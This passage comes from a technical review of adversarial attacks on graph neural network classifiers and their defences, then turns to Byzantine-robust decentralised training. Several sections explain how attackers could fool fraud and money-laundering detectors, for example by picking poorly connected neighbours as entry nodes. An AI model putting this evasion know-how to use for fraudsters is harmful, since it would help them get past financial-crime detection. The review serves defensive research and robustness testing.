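Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues published in 2018, replaces the GCN with a linear surrogate, for which it can calculate the effect of each change exactly. It makes the most damaging change, recalculates and repeats until it has made the allowed number of changes. That number was the target's number of links plus two, enough in a direct attack to remove every link and add two others. After each attack, the researchers retrained the real classifier ten times. The table gives the share of targets that a GCN still labelled correctly on two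 citation networks (Cora and Citeseer) and a network of political blogs (PolBlogs).

| Dataset | No attack | Random links to other classes | Nettack, direct | Nettack, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90% | 61% | 1% | 67% |
| Citeseer | 88% | 60% | 2% | 62% |
| PolBlogs | 93% | 36% | 6% | 86% |

The direct attack almost always worked. The indirect attack did less damage on all three networks than linking the target to random nodes of other classes. Access to the target's own links helped the attacker more than a clever choice of changes elsewhere.

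Two years later, Takahashi (2020) introduced a stronger indirect attack in *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks*. It alters the features of a single node and leaves every link unchanged. Despite the word "poisoning" in the title, this is an evasion attack, because the classifier has already been trained. Against a two-layer GCN, altering a random node two links from the target succeeded in 92% of attempts on one citation network and in all attempts on another. Selecting the node deliberately raised the 92% to 99%.

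To choose which node to change, Takahashi scores each candidate by taking one divided by the number of neighbours of the middle node on each route to the target, then adding the results. A candidate that reaches the target through two nodes, with four and five neighbours, scores 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45, while one that goes through a single node with ten neighbours scores 0.1. The lowest-scoring candidates needed changes about 9 times as large as those needed for the highest-scoring candidates on one dataset, and 18 times as large on the other.

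Deeper networks could be attacked from further away, though less reliably. From three links away, the attack succeeded against a three-layer network in 54% of attempts on one dataset and 87% on the other. From four links away, it succeeded against a four-layer network in 17% and 64%. On one dataset, the attack also had a recorded success rate of 8% against the two-layer network from three links away, which the network's structure makes impossible. A few of the counted successes may therefore have another cause, such as targets that already had the label the attacker wanted.

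These success rates also depend on Takahashi setting no fixed limit on the size of the change. When the change could be no larger than 1 on his scale, success from two links away on the first dataset fell to about 65% with a chosen node and 40% with a random one. Each feature records whether a word appears in a paper, so a real paper can only have values of 0 or 1, but the attack could use any value in between.

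Altering a node often changed labels besides the target's. In attacks from two links away on the first dataset, half the attempts flipped more than 13 other labels. Takahashi tried penalising these extra flips, since having fewer of them would help an attacker stay hidden, but the penalty made little difference. A defender may notice a cluster of labels changing at once more easily than the single label the attacker wanted to flip.

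### Choosing the entry node

In *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020) limit the changes more tightly. The attacker controls one node and may alter fewer features than an average node has, so that the altered post or paper doesn't stand out. They report in the introduction that accuracy falls by 7 percentage points on average when the attacker's node is a random one within the target's reach, and by 35 points when the attacker can choose it. The results table in the revised paper shows a smaller gap, with an average loss across four datasets of about 9 points for a random node and 23 to 25 points for a chosen one. The loss reaches 35 points only on the Twitter dataset.

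In both sets of figures, the choice of entry node matters a great deal, and choosing well is easy. One method used the classifier's gradients, which measure how strongly each node affects the result. The other picked the target's neighbour with the fewest neighbours of its own. This simpler rule did more damage on three of the four datasets, as the GCN's weights would suggest. An attacker can follow it without knowing anything about the classifier, and a defender can use it just as easily to list the accounts around an important node that most need watching.

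An attacker who wants to flip as many labels as possible faces the influence maximisation problem that Kempe and colleagues studied. *GAIM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) bases an attack on this problem. It excludes well-connected nodes, such as celebrities' accounts, because they are hard to hijack, and limits how many nodes and features the attacker may alter. It uses a linear surrogate to work out how many nearby labels each remaining node could flip. It counts only flips towards the same wrong class, because changes that push neighbours towards different classes can work against each other when combined. A greedy search then picks the nodes.

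As with agents that decide by majority, scoring nodes one at a time can miss joint attacks. In the averaging example, lowering one neighbour's score by 1 point brings the average to 0.15 and leaves the label unchanged, but lowering two neighbours' scores by 1 point each brings it to −0.1 and changes the label. A defender who ranks nodes this way should also test small groups, starting with accounts that the same person might control.

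### Adding nodes instead of hijacking them

Fraudsters often find it easier to open new accounts than to take over old ones. *Stronger and Transferable Node Injection Attacks* (Jain and Dutta, 2024) lets the attacker add a limited number of nodes and links, with limits on the new nodes' features, but not change anything already in the graph. Jain and Dutta prepare the attack on a surrogate model, then test it on a classifier that the attacker cannot inspect. Attacks can fail to transfer because they fit the surrogate too closely. Slightly disturbing the surrogate's parameters beforehand improved transfer by about 3 percentage points on the Cora dataset.

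Fraudsters may also work together. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2024) studies attacks in which a gang adds nodes to a graph to make several of its members look harmless at once, in cases of spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud. Earlier methods mostly chose a new node's features and its links one after the other. The paper's method chooses them together for all the new nodes, and it did more damage than earlier methods on five real-world graphs. Defenders who check new accounts one by one may therefore miss a group whose effect comes from how its members combine.

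### Fairer tests and narrower attackers

Recent work suggests that the early success rates are less general than they looked. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks under the same conditions in more than 453,000 experiments. Many earlier studies had copied Nettack's choice of targets: ten nodes that the classifier labelled with high confidence, ten that it only just labelled correctly, and twenty picked at random. Ngo and colleagues argue that this leaves out many well-connected nodes, whose labels are harder to change. They added the ten best-connected and the ten least-connected nodes that the classifier had labelled correctly, and they tuned each classifier properly before attacking it.

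When the attacker could change one link on Cora, the established methods changed the classifier's predictions for between 26% and 32% of the targets. The narrow range suggests that the choice of method matters less than separate papers imply. Finkelshtein and colleagues had found a much larger effect, with the best single link cutting accuracy on Cora from about 80% to 30%. But their attacker could use the classifier's gradients to choose any link in the graph, and they didn't reserve a fifth of the targets for the best-connected nodes, so the two results are not directly comparable. Ngo and colleagues also found that retraining did not protect the classifier on average. Nettack's success rate on Cora was 30% before retraining and 33% after.

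Many attack methods don't scale to large graphs. To reroute payments in a network of 8,192 accounts and 49,000 payments, a straightforward search has to consider every account as a new destination for every payment, which means adjusting about 400 million numbers at once. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) instead search a small random block of payments and destinations at a time, so the memory they need doesn't grow with the network. They keep the promising half of the payments and replace the rest. A bank can also use this method to run the attack as a test on a network of realistic size.

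In a test of the method on money laundering, the attacker can redirect only illicit transfers, and only to other accounts involved in laundering. The attacker can't add or remove transfers, or change their sender, amount or time. These limits reflect what launderers control. The detector ranks transfers by how suspicious they look, and its score (the area under the precision-recall curve) measures how well it ranks illicit transfers above legitimate ones. When the attacker redirected up to 5% of the illicit transfers, the score fell by less than 5%. When the attacker redirected half, it fell by at most a fifth. Redirecting the same number at random lowered the score much less.

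These results are far milder than Nettack's, but they come from synthetic data and use a different measure of success, so the limits on the attacker may not explain the whole difference. The attack may also be easier than it would be in practice, because the limits don't ensure that the money still ends up where the launderers want it. A gang that has to redirect half its transfers may find that the scheme no longer works.

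### How much access real attackers have

These attackers arguably know and control more than any real fraudster would. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that full access to a classifier's parameters and labels is often unrealistic. Even the launderers in the study by Heijmans and colleagues know the trained detector and the whole transaction graph it works on, whereas real launderers would normally see only their own accounts.

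However, keeping the classifier secret gives less protection than the objection suggests. In *Efficient, Direct, and Restricted Black-Box Graph Evasion Attacks*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) use *label propagation*, a simple method that spreads known labels along links with the same weights as a GCN. They prove that a node's influence under this method matches a corresponding measure of its influence in a GCN. An attacker who can see the target's neighbourhood can therefore work out which links to change without seeing the classifier. With four changed links per target on Cora, this attack succeeded 93% of the time against multi-layer networks, compared with 80% for an attack prepared on a two-layer surrogate. Zügner and colleagues report that Nettack still worked when the surrogate had only 10% or 20% of the network, taken from around the target.

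The objection is stronger for the attacker's control. Nettack did far less damage when it couldn't alter the target, and single-node attacks did far less when the attacker couldn't choose the entry node. Many real attackers have similar limits, since they can open accounts and change what those accounts do but can't easily delete a stranger's links or rewrite an old customer's history. None of these experiments attacked a fraud detector in use, where staff might also notice and block the accounts before the attack finished.

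A classifier that withstands a simulated attacker with unlimited access will also withstand a weaker one, but failing this test doesn't show that a real attacker would succeed. Since attackers often don't need the classifier's details, it makes sense for a defender to test against an attacker who knows the classifier and the target's surroundings, and to limit only what that attacker can change. For a bank, that might mean searching for the worst attack that a gang could carry out with twenty new accounts and its own transfers.

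## Hardening a classifier against attacks through its neighbours

In the averaging example, a single false score of −1.4 flipped an account's label from honest to fraudulent. A defender could remove the link that carried the score, combine the scores so as to limit the false score's effect, train the classifier on attacked graphs, or choose more carefully which accounts people label for training. Each of these has worked against some attacks, but many defences did much worse once the attacker took them into account.

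### Removing suspicious links

Most graph classifiers rely on *homophily*, the tendency of linked nodes to belong to the same class. Attacks such as Nettack tend to add links between dissimilar nodes, so some defences look for such links and delete them. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues describe and attack several of these defences in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023).

Jaccard-GCN compares two linked nodes by dividing the number of features they share by the number that at least one of them has. Two papers that each contain 20 of the listed words, with 5 in common, score 5/35, or about 0.14. If the score is below a set threshold, the defence deletes the link, then trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph. SVD-GCN keeps only the strongest patterns in the table of links, which weakens links that don't fit the graph's overall structure. GNNGuard compares neighbours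 again in every layer and filters out the dissimilar ones. ProGNN learns a cleaned graph and a classifier together, so training it takes a great deal of computation.

Cleaning also removes legitimate links between dissimilar nodes. Ngo and colleagues found that GNNGuard deleted every link in Chameleon, a network in which linked nodes often belong to different classes. No attack succeeded there, but only because the classifier no longer used the network.

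An attacker who knows the rule can evade it by adding only links that pass it. Mujkanovic and colleagues developed a first working attack on Jaccard-GCN in about half an hour and one on SVD-GCN in three days. Adding links to hubs worked particularly well against SVD-GCN, perhaps because hubs dominate the patterns it keeps. On Cora ML, a citation network, changing 2% of the links cut SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%.

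### Taking the median instead of the average

After the attack in the averaging example, the four scores were 0.4, −1.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Their median, halfway between the two middle scores, is 0.3, so the account keeps its honest label. Lowering the false score further would not help the attacker, because the median would still be 0.3 even if that score were −1,000.

The median also withstands the two fake accounts that flipped the average. With two extra scores of −1, the median is 0.3, and with three it is 0.2. A fourth fake account lowers it to −0.4 and flips the label, because there are then as many false scores as honest ones.

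Taking the median discards information. If one uncompromised neighbour has strong evidence of fraud and the others have none, the median excludes that evidence just as it would exclude a false score from an attacker. The median also changes abruptly when scores swap places, which makes training harder. A defence called Soft-Median-GDC therefore uses a smoothed version.

Nodes with few links get little protection. If a node has only one neighbour, the median of the two scores is the same as their average. The average paper in the Cora citation network has fewer than four links, so this is a common problem. An attacker can make it worse by deleting links, because it then takes fewer false scores to outweigh the genuine ones. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that deleting links was unusually effective against both Soft-Median-GDC and GNNGuard.

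### Training on attacked graphs

In *adversarial training*, the defender attacks the classifier while it is learning. In each round, an algorithm searches for a damaging change to the graph, and the defender then adjusts the classifier's weights so that it gives the right labels despite the change. The search slows every round, so the defender usually has to use a quick, approximate attack. The classifier may then learn to resist that attack but remain vulnerable to stronger ones.

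Adversarial training can also look much better in tests than it is. If a test attacks the same graph that the classifier trained on, the classifier can memorise the original graph and ignore the attacker's changes. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Gosch and colleagues showing that memorising gives perfect robustness in such a test, and that this makes adversarial training look falsely robust. Memorising does not help with nodes that were missing from the training graph, such as a newly opened account. *EvA* therefore trains the classifier on one part of the graph and attacks nodes that the classifier has not seen.

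### Training against the worst change to the links

Zhou and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks*, start from a simpler classifier, for which they can calculate an upper limit on the damage an attack does during training. Their *associative Markov network* labels all the nodes together. It gives every possible labelling y a score and chooses the labelling with the highest:

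score(y) = Σᵢ aᵢ(yᵢ) + Σ b(yᵢ), where the second sum covers only links (i, j) with yᵢ = yⱼ

Here aᵢ(k) measures how well label k fits node i's own features, and b(k) is a non-negative bonus for each link between two nodes labelled k. Suppose an account's features favour "honest" by 1 point, but it has links to three known fraudsters, each worth a bonus of 0.5 if the account is also labelled "fraudulent". The classifier picks "fraudulent", by 1.5 to 1. If the fraudsters delete two of the links, it picks "honest", by 1 to 0.5.

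Ordinary training looks for weights that make the true labelling ŷ score higher than every other labelling by at least the number of labels the other one gets wrong. It minimises ½‖w‖² + Cξ, where w contains all the weights, ξ is the largest shortfall from that margin, and C sets how much the shortfall matters compared with keeping the weights small.

The robust version lets an attacker delete up to D links before the defender measures the shortfall. For each link, eᵢⱼ is 1 if the attacker keeps it and 0 if the attacker deletes it. The attacker chooses the deletions e and a wrong labelling y together, to maximise

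errors(y) + score(y, e) − score(ŷ, e)

This is an *integer programme*, a search in which every unknown is a whole number. It is hard to solve because the formula multiplies three unknowns, each of which is 0 or 1. A link adds to the score of y only if node i has label k, node j has label k and the link survives.

Zhou and Vorobeychik replace each product of three factors with a new variable z that can't exceed any of them. Because the bonuses are never negative, the attacker always wants z as large as possible, so z equals the smallest factor, which is the same as the product when every factor is zero or one. They then relax the problem by allowing fractions, such as half a deleted link. This makes it a *linear programme*, which computers can solve quickly.

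The relaxed problem still allows every real attack, so its maximum is an upper bound on the damage a real attack can do. Because the relaxed problem is a linear maximisation, it has a matching minimisation, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Replacing the attacker's maximisation with this dual turns the defender's problem into a single minimisation over the weights and some extra variables. This is a convex quadratic programme, so an algorithm can find its lowest point without getting stuck in a local minimum that isn't the lowest overall.

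The defender pays for this by preparing for an attacker who is slightly too strong. Zhou and Vorobeychik prove that the minimum of the relaxed problem exceeds the true minimum by no more than

(K + 3)/(K + 4) × C × |E| × ε

where K is the number of classes, |E| is the number of links and ε is the largest link bonus in the true best solution. To prove it, they round the fractional attack at random to a real one and show that each link's contribution keeps at least 1/(K + 4) of its value on average. With two classes, the limit is five-sixths of C|E|ε. That is a weak guarantee, because the part of the score that the relaxation can inflate never exceeds C|E|ε anyway. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

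Zhou and Vorobeychik tested it on news articles, university web pages and two citation networks, with two classes in each. The defender prepared for an attacker who could change 10% of the links, without knowing how strong the real one would be. After a small share of the links had changed, the ordinary network became less accurate than a classifier that ignores links. The robust network lost accuracy more slowly and remained more accurate than that classifier in every setting, even when the attacker could add links as well as delete them. When the nodes' own features were poor predictors of their class, links mattered more and attacks did more damage.

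Zhou and Vorobeychik also tried a poisoning attack designed for GCNs. It badly damaged an ordinary GCN and an adversarially trained one, but had almost no effect on the robust network. This comparison favours the robust network, since the attack was built for a different kind of classifier. The tests with deleted and added links are better evidence because Zhou and Vorobeychik designed those attacks for the robust network.

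Without an attack, the robust network was more accurate than the GCN on the news articles, where about 10% of links joined different classes, but slightly less accurate on the web pages. The gap on the web pages widened when the researchers removed misleading links, so a defender with very clean data would lose more accuracy by using the robust network.

### Choosing which nodes to label

Researchers usually choose at random which nodes to label for training. Miller, Çamurcu and colleagues (2020), in *Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification*, noticed that classifiers more often got a node right if many of its neighbours were labelled. They tried two ways of using this. One labels the best-connected nodes in each class. The other, GreedyCover, repeatedly labels the node with the most neighbours that have no labelled neighbour yet. Once every node has a labelled neighbour,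 it does the same for nodes that have only one, and so on.

The table shows how many links Nettack had to change, on average, to succeed against half or four-fifths of its targets. The attacker could alter the targets' neighbours but not the targets themselves. The defender labelled 10% of the nodes, except in the "Random 30%" column.

| Dataset and attack success rate | Random 10% | Random 30% | Best-connected | GreedyCover |
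|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer, 50% | 3.4 | 6.7 | 10.9 | 8.7 |
| CiteSeer, 80% | 12.5 | 14.9 | 41.0 | 27.9 |
| Cora, 50% | 5.2 | 8.5 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| Cora, 80% | 13.8 | 21.5 | 29.3 | 17.0 |

Choosing the sample well often made the attacker do two to four times as much work, and usually helped more than labelling three times as many nodes at random. These figures are averages over only five trials, and some are imprecise, such as the 29.3 for Cora, which has a standard error of 6.4.

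The 2020 results suggested that this robustness might come with lower accuracy. On the network of political blogs, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that here gives each class equal weight) was 0.952 when the nodes to label were chosen at random, 0.939 when the best-connected nodes were labelled, and 0.911 when GreedyCover chose them. A larger study, *Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks* (Miller, Chan and Eliassi-Rad, 2023), modified GreedyCover to balance the classes and found no consistent loss of accuracy. Labelling the best-connected nodes still reduced accuracy somewhat with most classifiers.

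The later study also found that choosing labels helped less when the attacker could alter the target's own links, since one or two changes were often enough for the attack to succeed. On PubMed, the largest of the four networks, random labels gave the most robust classifier.

Label selection leaves the classifier unchanged, so a defender can combine it with other defences. In a small test with an adaptive attack, GNNGuard and SVD-GCN both lost accuracy, but they kept more of it with GreedyCover's labels than with random ones. An attacker might try to manipulate the selection, for example by adding links until its own accounts are connected well enough for the defender to label them. The 2020 study included a version of Nettack adapted to the defence, but the only adaptation was to avoid changes that would have altered the sample, so the results don't show how much damage such an attacker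 could do.

### Proving that a label cannot change

A *certificate* is a proof that no attack within a stated budget changes a given prediction, whereas experiments can show only that the attacks tried have failed. A common way to get a certificate is *randomised smoothing*, in which the defender makes many copies of the graph, changes each at random, runs the classifier on every copy and takes the most common label.

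Suppose the random noise deletes each link with a probability of 0.8, and the classifier labels an account honest in 90% of the copies and fraudulent in the rest. If an attacker adds one link, the noise deletes it in 80% of the copies, and those copies have the same distribution as copies of the original graph. The classifier must therefore still label the account honest in at least 0.8 × 90% = 72% of all copies. This minimum falls to 57.6% with two added links and 46.1% with three. The account has a certificate against any two added links but not against three, because a majority is no longer guaranteed.

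The same noise gives better protection against deletions. If the attacker deletes seven links, about 21% of the original copies would already have lost all seven to the noise. Even if every vote for "fraudulent", 10% of the total, came from those copies, "honest" would still have a narrow majority among them, so the certificate covers seven deleted links.

The argument works only if the noise deletes a lot of the links. If it deleted only half, the guaranteed share after one added link would be 45%, which is too low for a certificate against additions. But a classifier that uses only a fifth of the links may make more mistakes when nobody is attacking. *AuditVotes* (2025) aims to improve this trade-off. It also describes a method that splits the graph into fixed groups, each of which votes on a label for the whole graph. Each inserted node appears in only one group, so if 11 groups vote 9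 to 2, the attacker would need at least four nodes to change the result. More groups make the vote harder to overturn, but each group then contains less information.

In practice the defender estimates the vote shares from a limited number of copies, so a smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong. A missing certificate means only that smoothing couldn't rule out an attack, not that one exists.

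### One altered graph for every node

An attacker has to alter one graph that all the nodes share. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Collective Robustness Certificates* that a defender who certifies each node separately and counts the successes gets too pessimistic a total, because this method lets the attacker use a different altered graph against each node.

Suppose an attacker can make two changes, and ten accounts sit in separate parts of the network. Each account's label is certified to withstand one nearby change but not two. If the accounts are checked separately, no label is certified against this attacker. But altering any one label would take both changes near that account, leaving none for the others. At least nine labels are therefore safe, although nobody can say in advance which nine.

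Real neighbourhoods overlap, so Schuchardt and colleagues calculate how an attacker would best spread the budget. Let pₙ be the smallest number of changes at which node n's own certificate fails, let bₘ be the number of changes at node m, and let B be the total budget. The calculation maximises the number of nodes without protection, Σtₙ, subject to

Σ bₘ ≥ pₙtₙ for every node n, summing over the nodes m that can affect n

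Σ bₘ ≤ B, summing over all nodes

where tₙ is 1 if node n loses its protection and 0 otherwise. As with the robust Markov network, allowing fractions makes the problem fast to solve and can only overstate what the attacker achieves, so the guarantee still holds.

On the Citeseer network, separate certificates covered an average of 7.18 deleted features, while the collective certificate covered 351.73. This average gives more weight to budgets at which more nodes are safe. The 351.73 deletions are spread over the whole graph of 2,110 papers, so a single paper couldn't necessarily lose that many words and keep its label. The method can also assume a limit on how much the attacker changes at each node. On Cora ML, with a budget of 1,000 deleted links, allowing only one deletion per node more than doubled the share of nodes with a guarantee.

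The improvement depends on each change affecting only nearby nodes. If an attacker can add links, one new link can bring any node within reach of any other, so every change might affect every node, and the collective certificate is then no better than the separate ones. Schuchardt and colleagues call added links "inherently harder and less relevant in practice", but that seems wrong for fraud, where following a stranger or sending a small payment may be the easiest change to make. The method is more useful where the attacker can alter only the contents of existing accounts.

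### Attackers who know the defence

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and tested seven well-known ones. Most earlier studies had prepared an attack on an ordinary GCN, then applied the same altered graph to the defended classifier. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence and designed an *adaptive attack* for it. When part of a defence blocked the search for effective changes to the graph, they replaced that part with a smoother approximation during the search, then tested the altered graph on the complete defence.

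The researchers plotted accuracy against the number of changed links. For attacks on the whole graph, they measured how far the curve stayed above the accuracy of a classifier that ignores links. By their measures, adaptive attacks lowered robustness by 40% on average compared with the usual tests. Almost half the defences did worse than an ordinary GCN tuned with equal care. GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features, and the soft median kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their inventors had reported.

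The tests left out adversarial training, and nearly all of them used two small citation networks. Real attackers also rarely know a defence in full, but they may succeed without knowing exactly which one is in use, because Mujkanovic and colleagues found that graphs altered to fool one defence often damaged others too. They published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences, and *GPromptShield* (2026) uses a set of about 2,700 of them. Passing is weak evidence of robustness, since SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had lacked the adaptive attack designed against it.

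Attacks have also improved since then. Most use gradients, which can be misleading when several links change together. Akhondzadeh and colleagues instead use an evolutionary search, which starts with random lists of links to change, keeps the lists that do the most damage, combines them and makes further random changes. Accuracy fell by about 11% more on average than under the best earlier attack. The search needs only the classifier's outputs, so it adapts to a defence without the attacker having to understand how the defence works. It can also reduce the number of nodes that qualify for a certificate. The remaining certificates are still correct, but a defender who certifies an already altered graph may get fewer of them.

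Some defences did better in the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues. With one changed link, attacks on three homophilous networks flipped an average of 5% to 6% of the targets against GNNGuard, compared with about 30% for most attacks on an ordinary GCN. On two networks where linked nodes often differ in class, the RUNG defence kept the success rate of evasion attacks below 3%, although some poisoning attacks still succeeded about a fifth of the time. But Ngo and colleagues deliberately left out attacks designed to get around a particular defence, so their results are most relevant to an attacker who doesn't know which defence is in use.

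Even in that setting, the attacks may have been too weak. Ngo and colleagues included a crude attack that picks links using only the nodes' features and number of neighbours. It was the least effective of the seven attacks on undefended classifiers for homophilous networks, but it did the most damage in 19 of 45 evasion tests against defended ones. The more elaborate attacks seem closely fitted to undefended classifiers, so their failure against a defence is little evidence of how well an attack designed to beat that defence would do.

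## Training jointly when a participant may be compromised

When several participants train a model together, the honest ones can limit the damage from a compromised one by averaging contributions more carefully. This works only if they have enough honest neighbours, and it can suppress the contributions of honest participants whose data are unusual.

### How one false update travels

In each round of decentralised training, a participant adjusts the parameters of its own copy of the model (a long list of numbers) to fit its own data slightly better, then averages them with its neighbours' parameters:

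yᵢ = xᵢ − ηgᵢ

xᵢ′ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼyⱼ

Here xᵢ and xᵢ′ are node i's parameters at the start and end of the round. The gradient gᵢ measures how quickly the error on node i's data changes as each parameter increases, and η is a small step size. The sum covers node i and its neighbours, and the weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1.

One common weighting rule gives the link between two nodes a weight of 1/(1 + m), where m is the number of neighbours of the better-connected node, and leaves the remaining weight to the node itself. In a ring, each node has two neighbours, so every weight is 1/3. Suppose nine nodes in a ring all hold 0, no node takes gradient steps, and an attacker sets one node's value to 9 a single time. After one round, that node and its two neighbours hold 3 each. After two rounds, five nodes hold 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, and with further rounds all nine values approach 1.

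The effect on the first node shrinks, but the total across the ring stays at 9. In real training, gradient steps by the honest nodes gradually remove the shift, because the original parameters still fit their data better. An attacker can prevent this by sending a false value in every round. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, point out that when nodes only average, a single node that never changes its value can bring all the others to that value.

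### Three ways to combine five numbers

A *Byzantine* participant may send anything. The name comes from a puzzle about an army in which some generals are traitors. Researchers usually assume that Byzantine participants know every honest participant's data and model, work together, and can send different values to different neighbours. Byzantine participants can't alter an honest participant's model or the messages between honest participants.

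Suppose a node's own value for one parameter is 1.0. Its three honest neighbours send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a Byzantine neighbour sends −8.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (1.0 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1 − 8) / 5 | −0.8 |
| Trimmed mean | (1.0 + 0.9 + 1.0) / 3 | 0.97 |
| Clipping at 0.2 | 1.0 + (−0.1 + 0 + 0.1 − 0.2) / 5 | 0.96 |

The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest values. Clipping limits the difference between each neighbour's value and the node's own to 0.2, so −8 counts as 0.8. Both are forms of *robust aggregation*, which combines inputs so that a few extreme ones have limited effect, as the median does in a classifier. The attacker gains no more by sending −8 than by sending 0.9 to a node that trims or 0.8 to a node that clips.

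LeBlanc and colleagues prove that trimming keeps an honest node's new value between the lowest and highest honest values of the previous round, provided the node discards at least as many values at each end as it has compromised neighbours. Clipping at a fixed threshold doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the threshold is 0.2, all the honest nodes agree on 1.0, and one in five of the values that each of them averages is false. The attacker can then lower every honest node's value by 0.04 per round, or by a full point in 25 rounds. The threshold therefore has to shrink as the honest nodes come to agree.

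### When trimming works

In the version of trimming that LeBlanc and colleagues study, a node discards up to F of the values above its own and up to F of those below, then averages the rest with its own. A node can do this without a map of the network. But the honest nodes may never agree, even without an attacker.

LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight honest nodes in two groups of four. Each node is linked to everyone in its own group and to two nodes in the other. All nodes in one group start with the same value, all nodes in the other start with a different one, and F is 2. Every node discards both values from the other group, so no node's value ever changes. By an older measure, this network is well connected, since an attacker would have to remove five nodes to split it. That would be enough to withstand two attackers if the nodes could compare messages arriving by separate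 routes, but these nodes use only values from their immediate neighbours.

LeBlanc and colleagues therefore use a different measure. A network is *r-robust* if, for any two non-overlapping groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbours outside its own group. The network of eight nodes is not 3-robust, because no node in either group of four has more than two neighbours outside its group.

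According to *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012), a (2F + 1)-robust network is enough for honest nodes to reach agreement if each has at most F compromised neighbours. Suppose one group holds high values and another holds low ones. Some node in one of the groups has at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside its group, and at least F + 1 of them are honest. The node discards at most F values in the direction of the other group, so it keeps at least one honest value from outside its own, which draws it towards the others. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) adds that honest nodes can fail to agree in some 2F-robust networks.

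Five fully connected nodes are 3-robust because the smaller of any two separate groups has at most two members, each with at least three neighbours outside the group. The network can therefore tolerate one compromised node. A ring is only 1-robust, however long it is, because each node in a stretch of two or more has at most one neighbour outside it.

LeBlanc and colleagues also find the exact condition when at most F nodes in the whole network are compromised and each sends the same value to all its neighbours. In any two non-overlapping groups, the nodes with at least F + 1 neighbours outside their own group must either number at least F + 1 in total or include every member of one group. If neither holds, the attacker could take over those nodes and hold their values constant. The remaining honest nodes in each group would then discard every value they received from outside it.

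These conditions are hard to check and to meet. Checking r-robustness directly on 30 nodes would mean examining about 100 trillion pairs of groups. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) describes a related limit on robust methods for sparse networks. If there are b attackers, the network must be connected well enough that splitting it would take the removal of at least 2b nodes. With 50 attackers among 1,000 participants, everyone would need at least 100 neighbours. All such limits also assume that an attacker can't join repeatedly under new names.

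### When clipping works

The theorems on trimming concern nodes that try to agree on a number, and they don't say how quickly the nodes get there. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, prove results about the speed of agreement and about training itself. Their rule, which they first called self-centred clipping, is

xᵢ′ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ[xᵢ + clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τᵢ)]

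where xⱼ is what neighbour j sends after its gradient step. The clip function treats the difference between two models as an arrow and shortens it to length τᵢ if it is longer. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) had introduced clipping around a shared starting point and proved that a single step is enough if that point is close to the honest average. Without a server to supply a shared point, each node uses its own model.

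The guarantees of He and colleagues depend on two quantities, δ and γ. δ is the largest share of weight that any honest node gives to compromised neighbours, which is 0.2 in the example with five numbers. The number of attackers doesn't matter in itself, because one attacker with links to everybody can do more harm than twenty at the edge of the network. The spectral gap γ measures how quickly the honest nodes would converge by plain averaging without the attackers. Each round would leave at most 1 − γ of their distance from the average. γ is 1 if the honest nodes are fully connected and 0 if some of them are cut off from the rest.

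With a suitable threshold, one round of clipping multiplies the typical distance between the honest nodes and their average by at most

1 − γ + c√δ

where c is a constant. If γ is smaller than c√δ, the theorem doesn't guarantee any progress towards agreement.

The theorem on training assumes that the honest nodes are connected, that δ is small compared with γ², that the error changes smoothly with the parameters, and that the noise in the gradients is limited. The average squared gradient of the honest nodes' shared error, which is zero where no small change could improve the model, then falls to roughly δζ²/γ². Here ζ² measures how much the honest nodes' gradients differ because their data differ. Halving γ quadruples this limit, but if all the honest nodes have similar data, ζ and the limit are both zero.

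He and colleagues say that robustness is provable when, for example, γ is 0.35 and δ is 10%. But a node can't calculate the threshold the theorem requires without knowing which neighbours are honest. In practice, He and colleagues base the threshold on the distances to a node's closest neighbours, which gives a slightly smaller value than the theorem requires. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) calls the choice of threshold the core of any clipping method.

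No rule works on every poorly connected network. Suppose two equally large groups, A and B, have a single link between them, and everyone in A holds 0. An attacker with links to both groups pretends to represent a third group as large as B. One of A's outside neighbours reports that everyone in the neighbour's own group holds 0, and the other reports 1. The true average is 0 if the first neighbour belongs to B and 0.5 if the second does. A has the same information in both cases, so its answer must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. The attacker needs only one node and two links, however large the groups are.

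He and colleagues also designed an attack to keep honest nodes' values apart. If a node holds 1.0 and its two honest neighbours hold 1.2, an attacker with the same weight as each neighbour can send 0.6, and the plain average stays at 1.0. When they tested the attack against clipping in a network of two weakly linked groups, the model became much worse as the attackers' weight grew. With a large enough weight, averaging the models of both groups gave a worse model than averaging within either group. He and colleagues recommend adding a few random links to any weakly connected network.

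### How position and data change the damage

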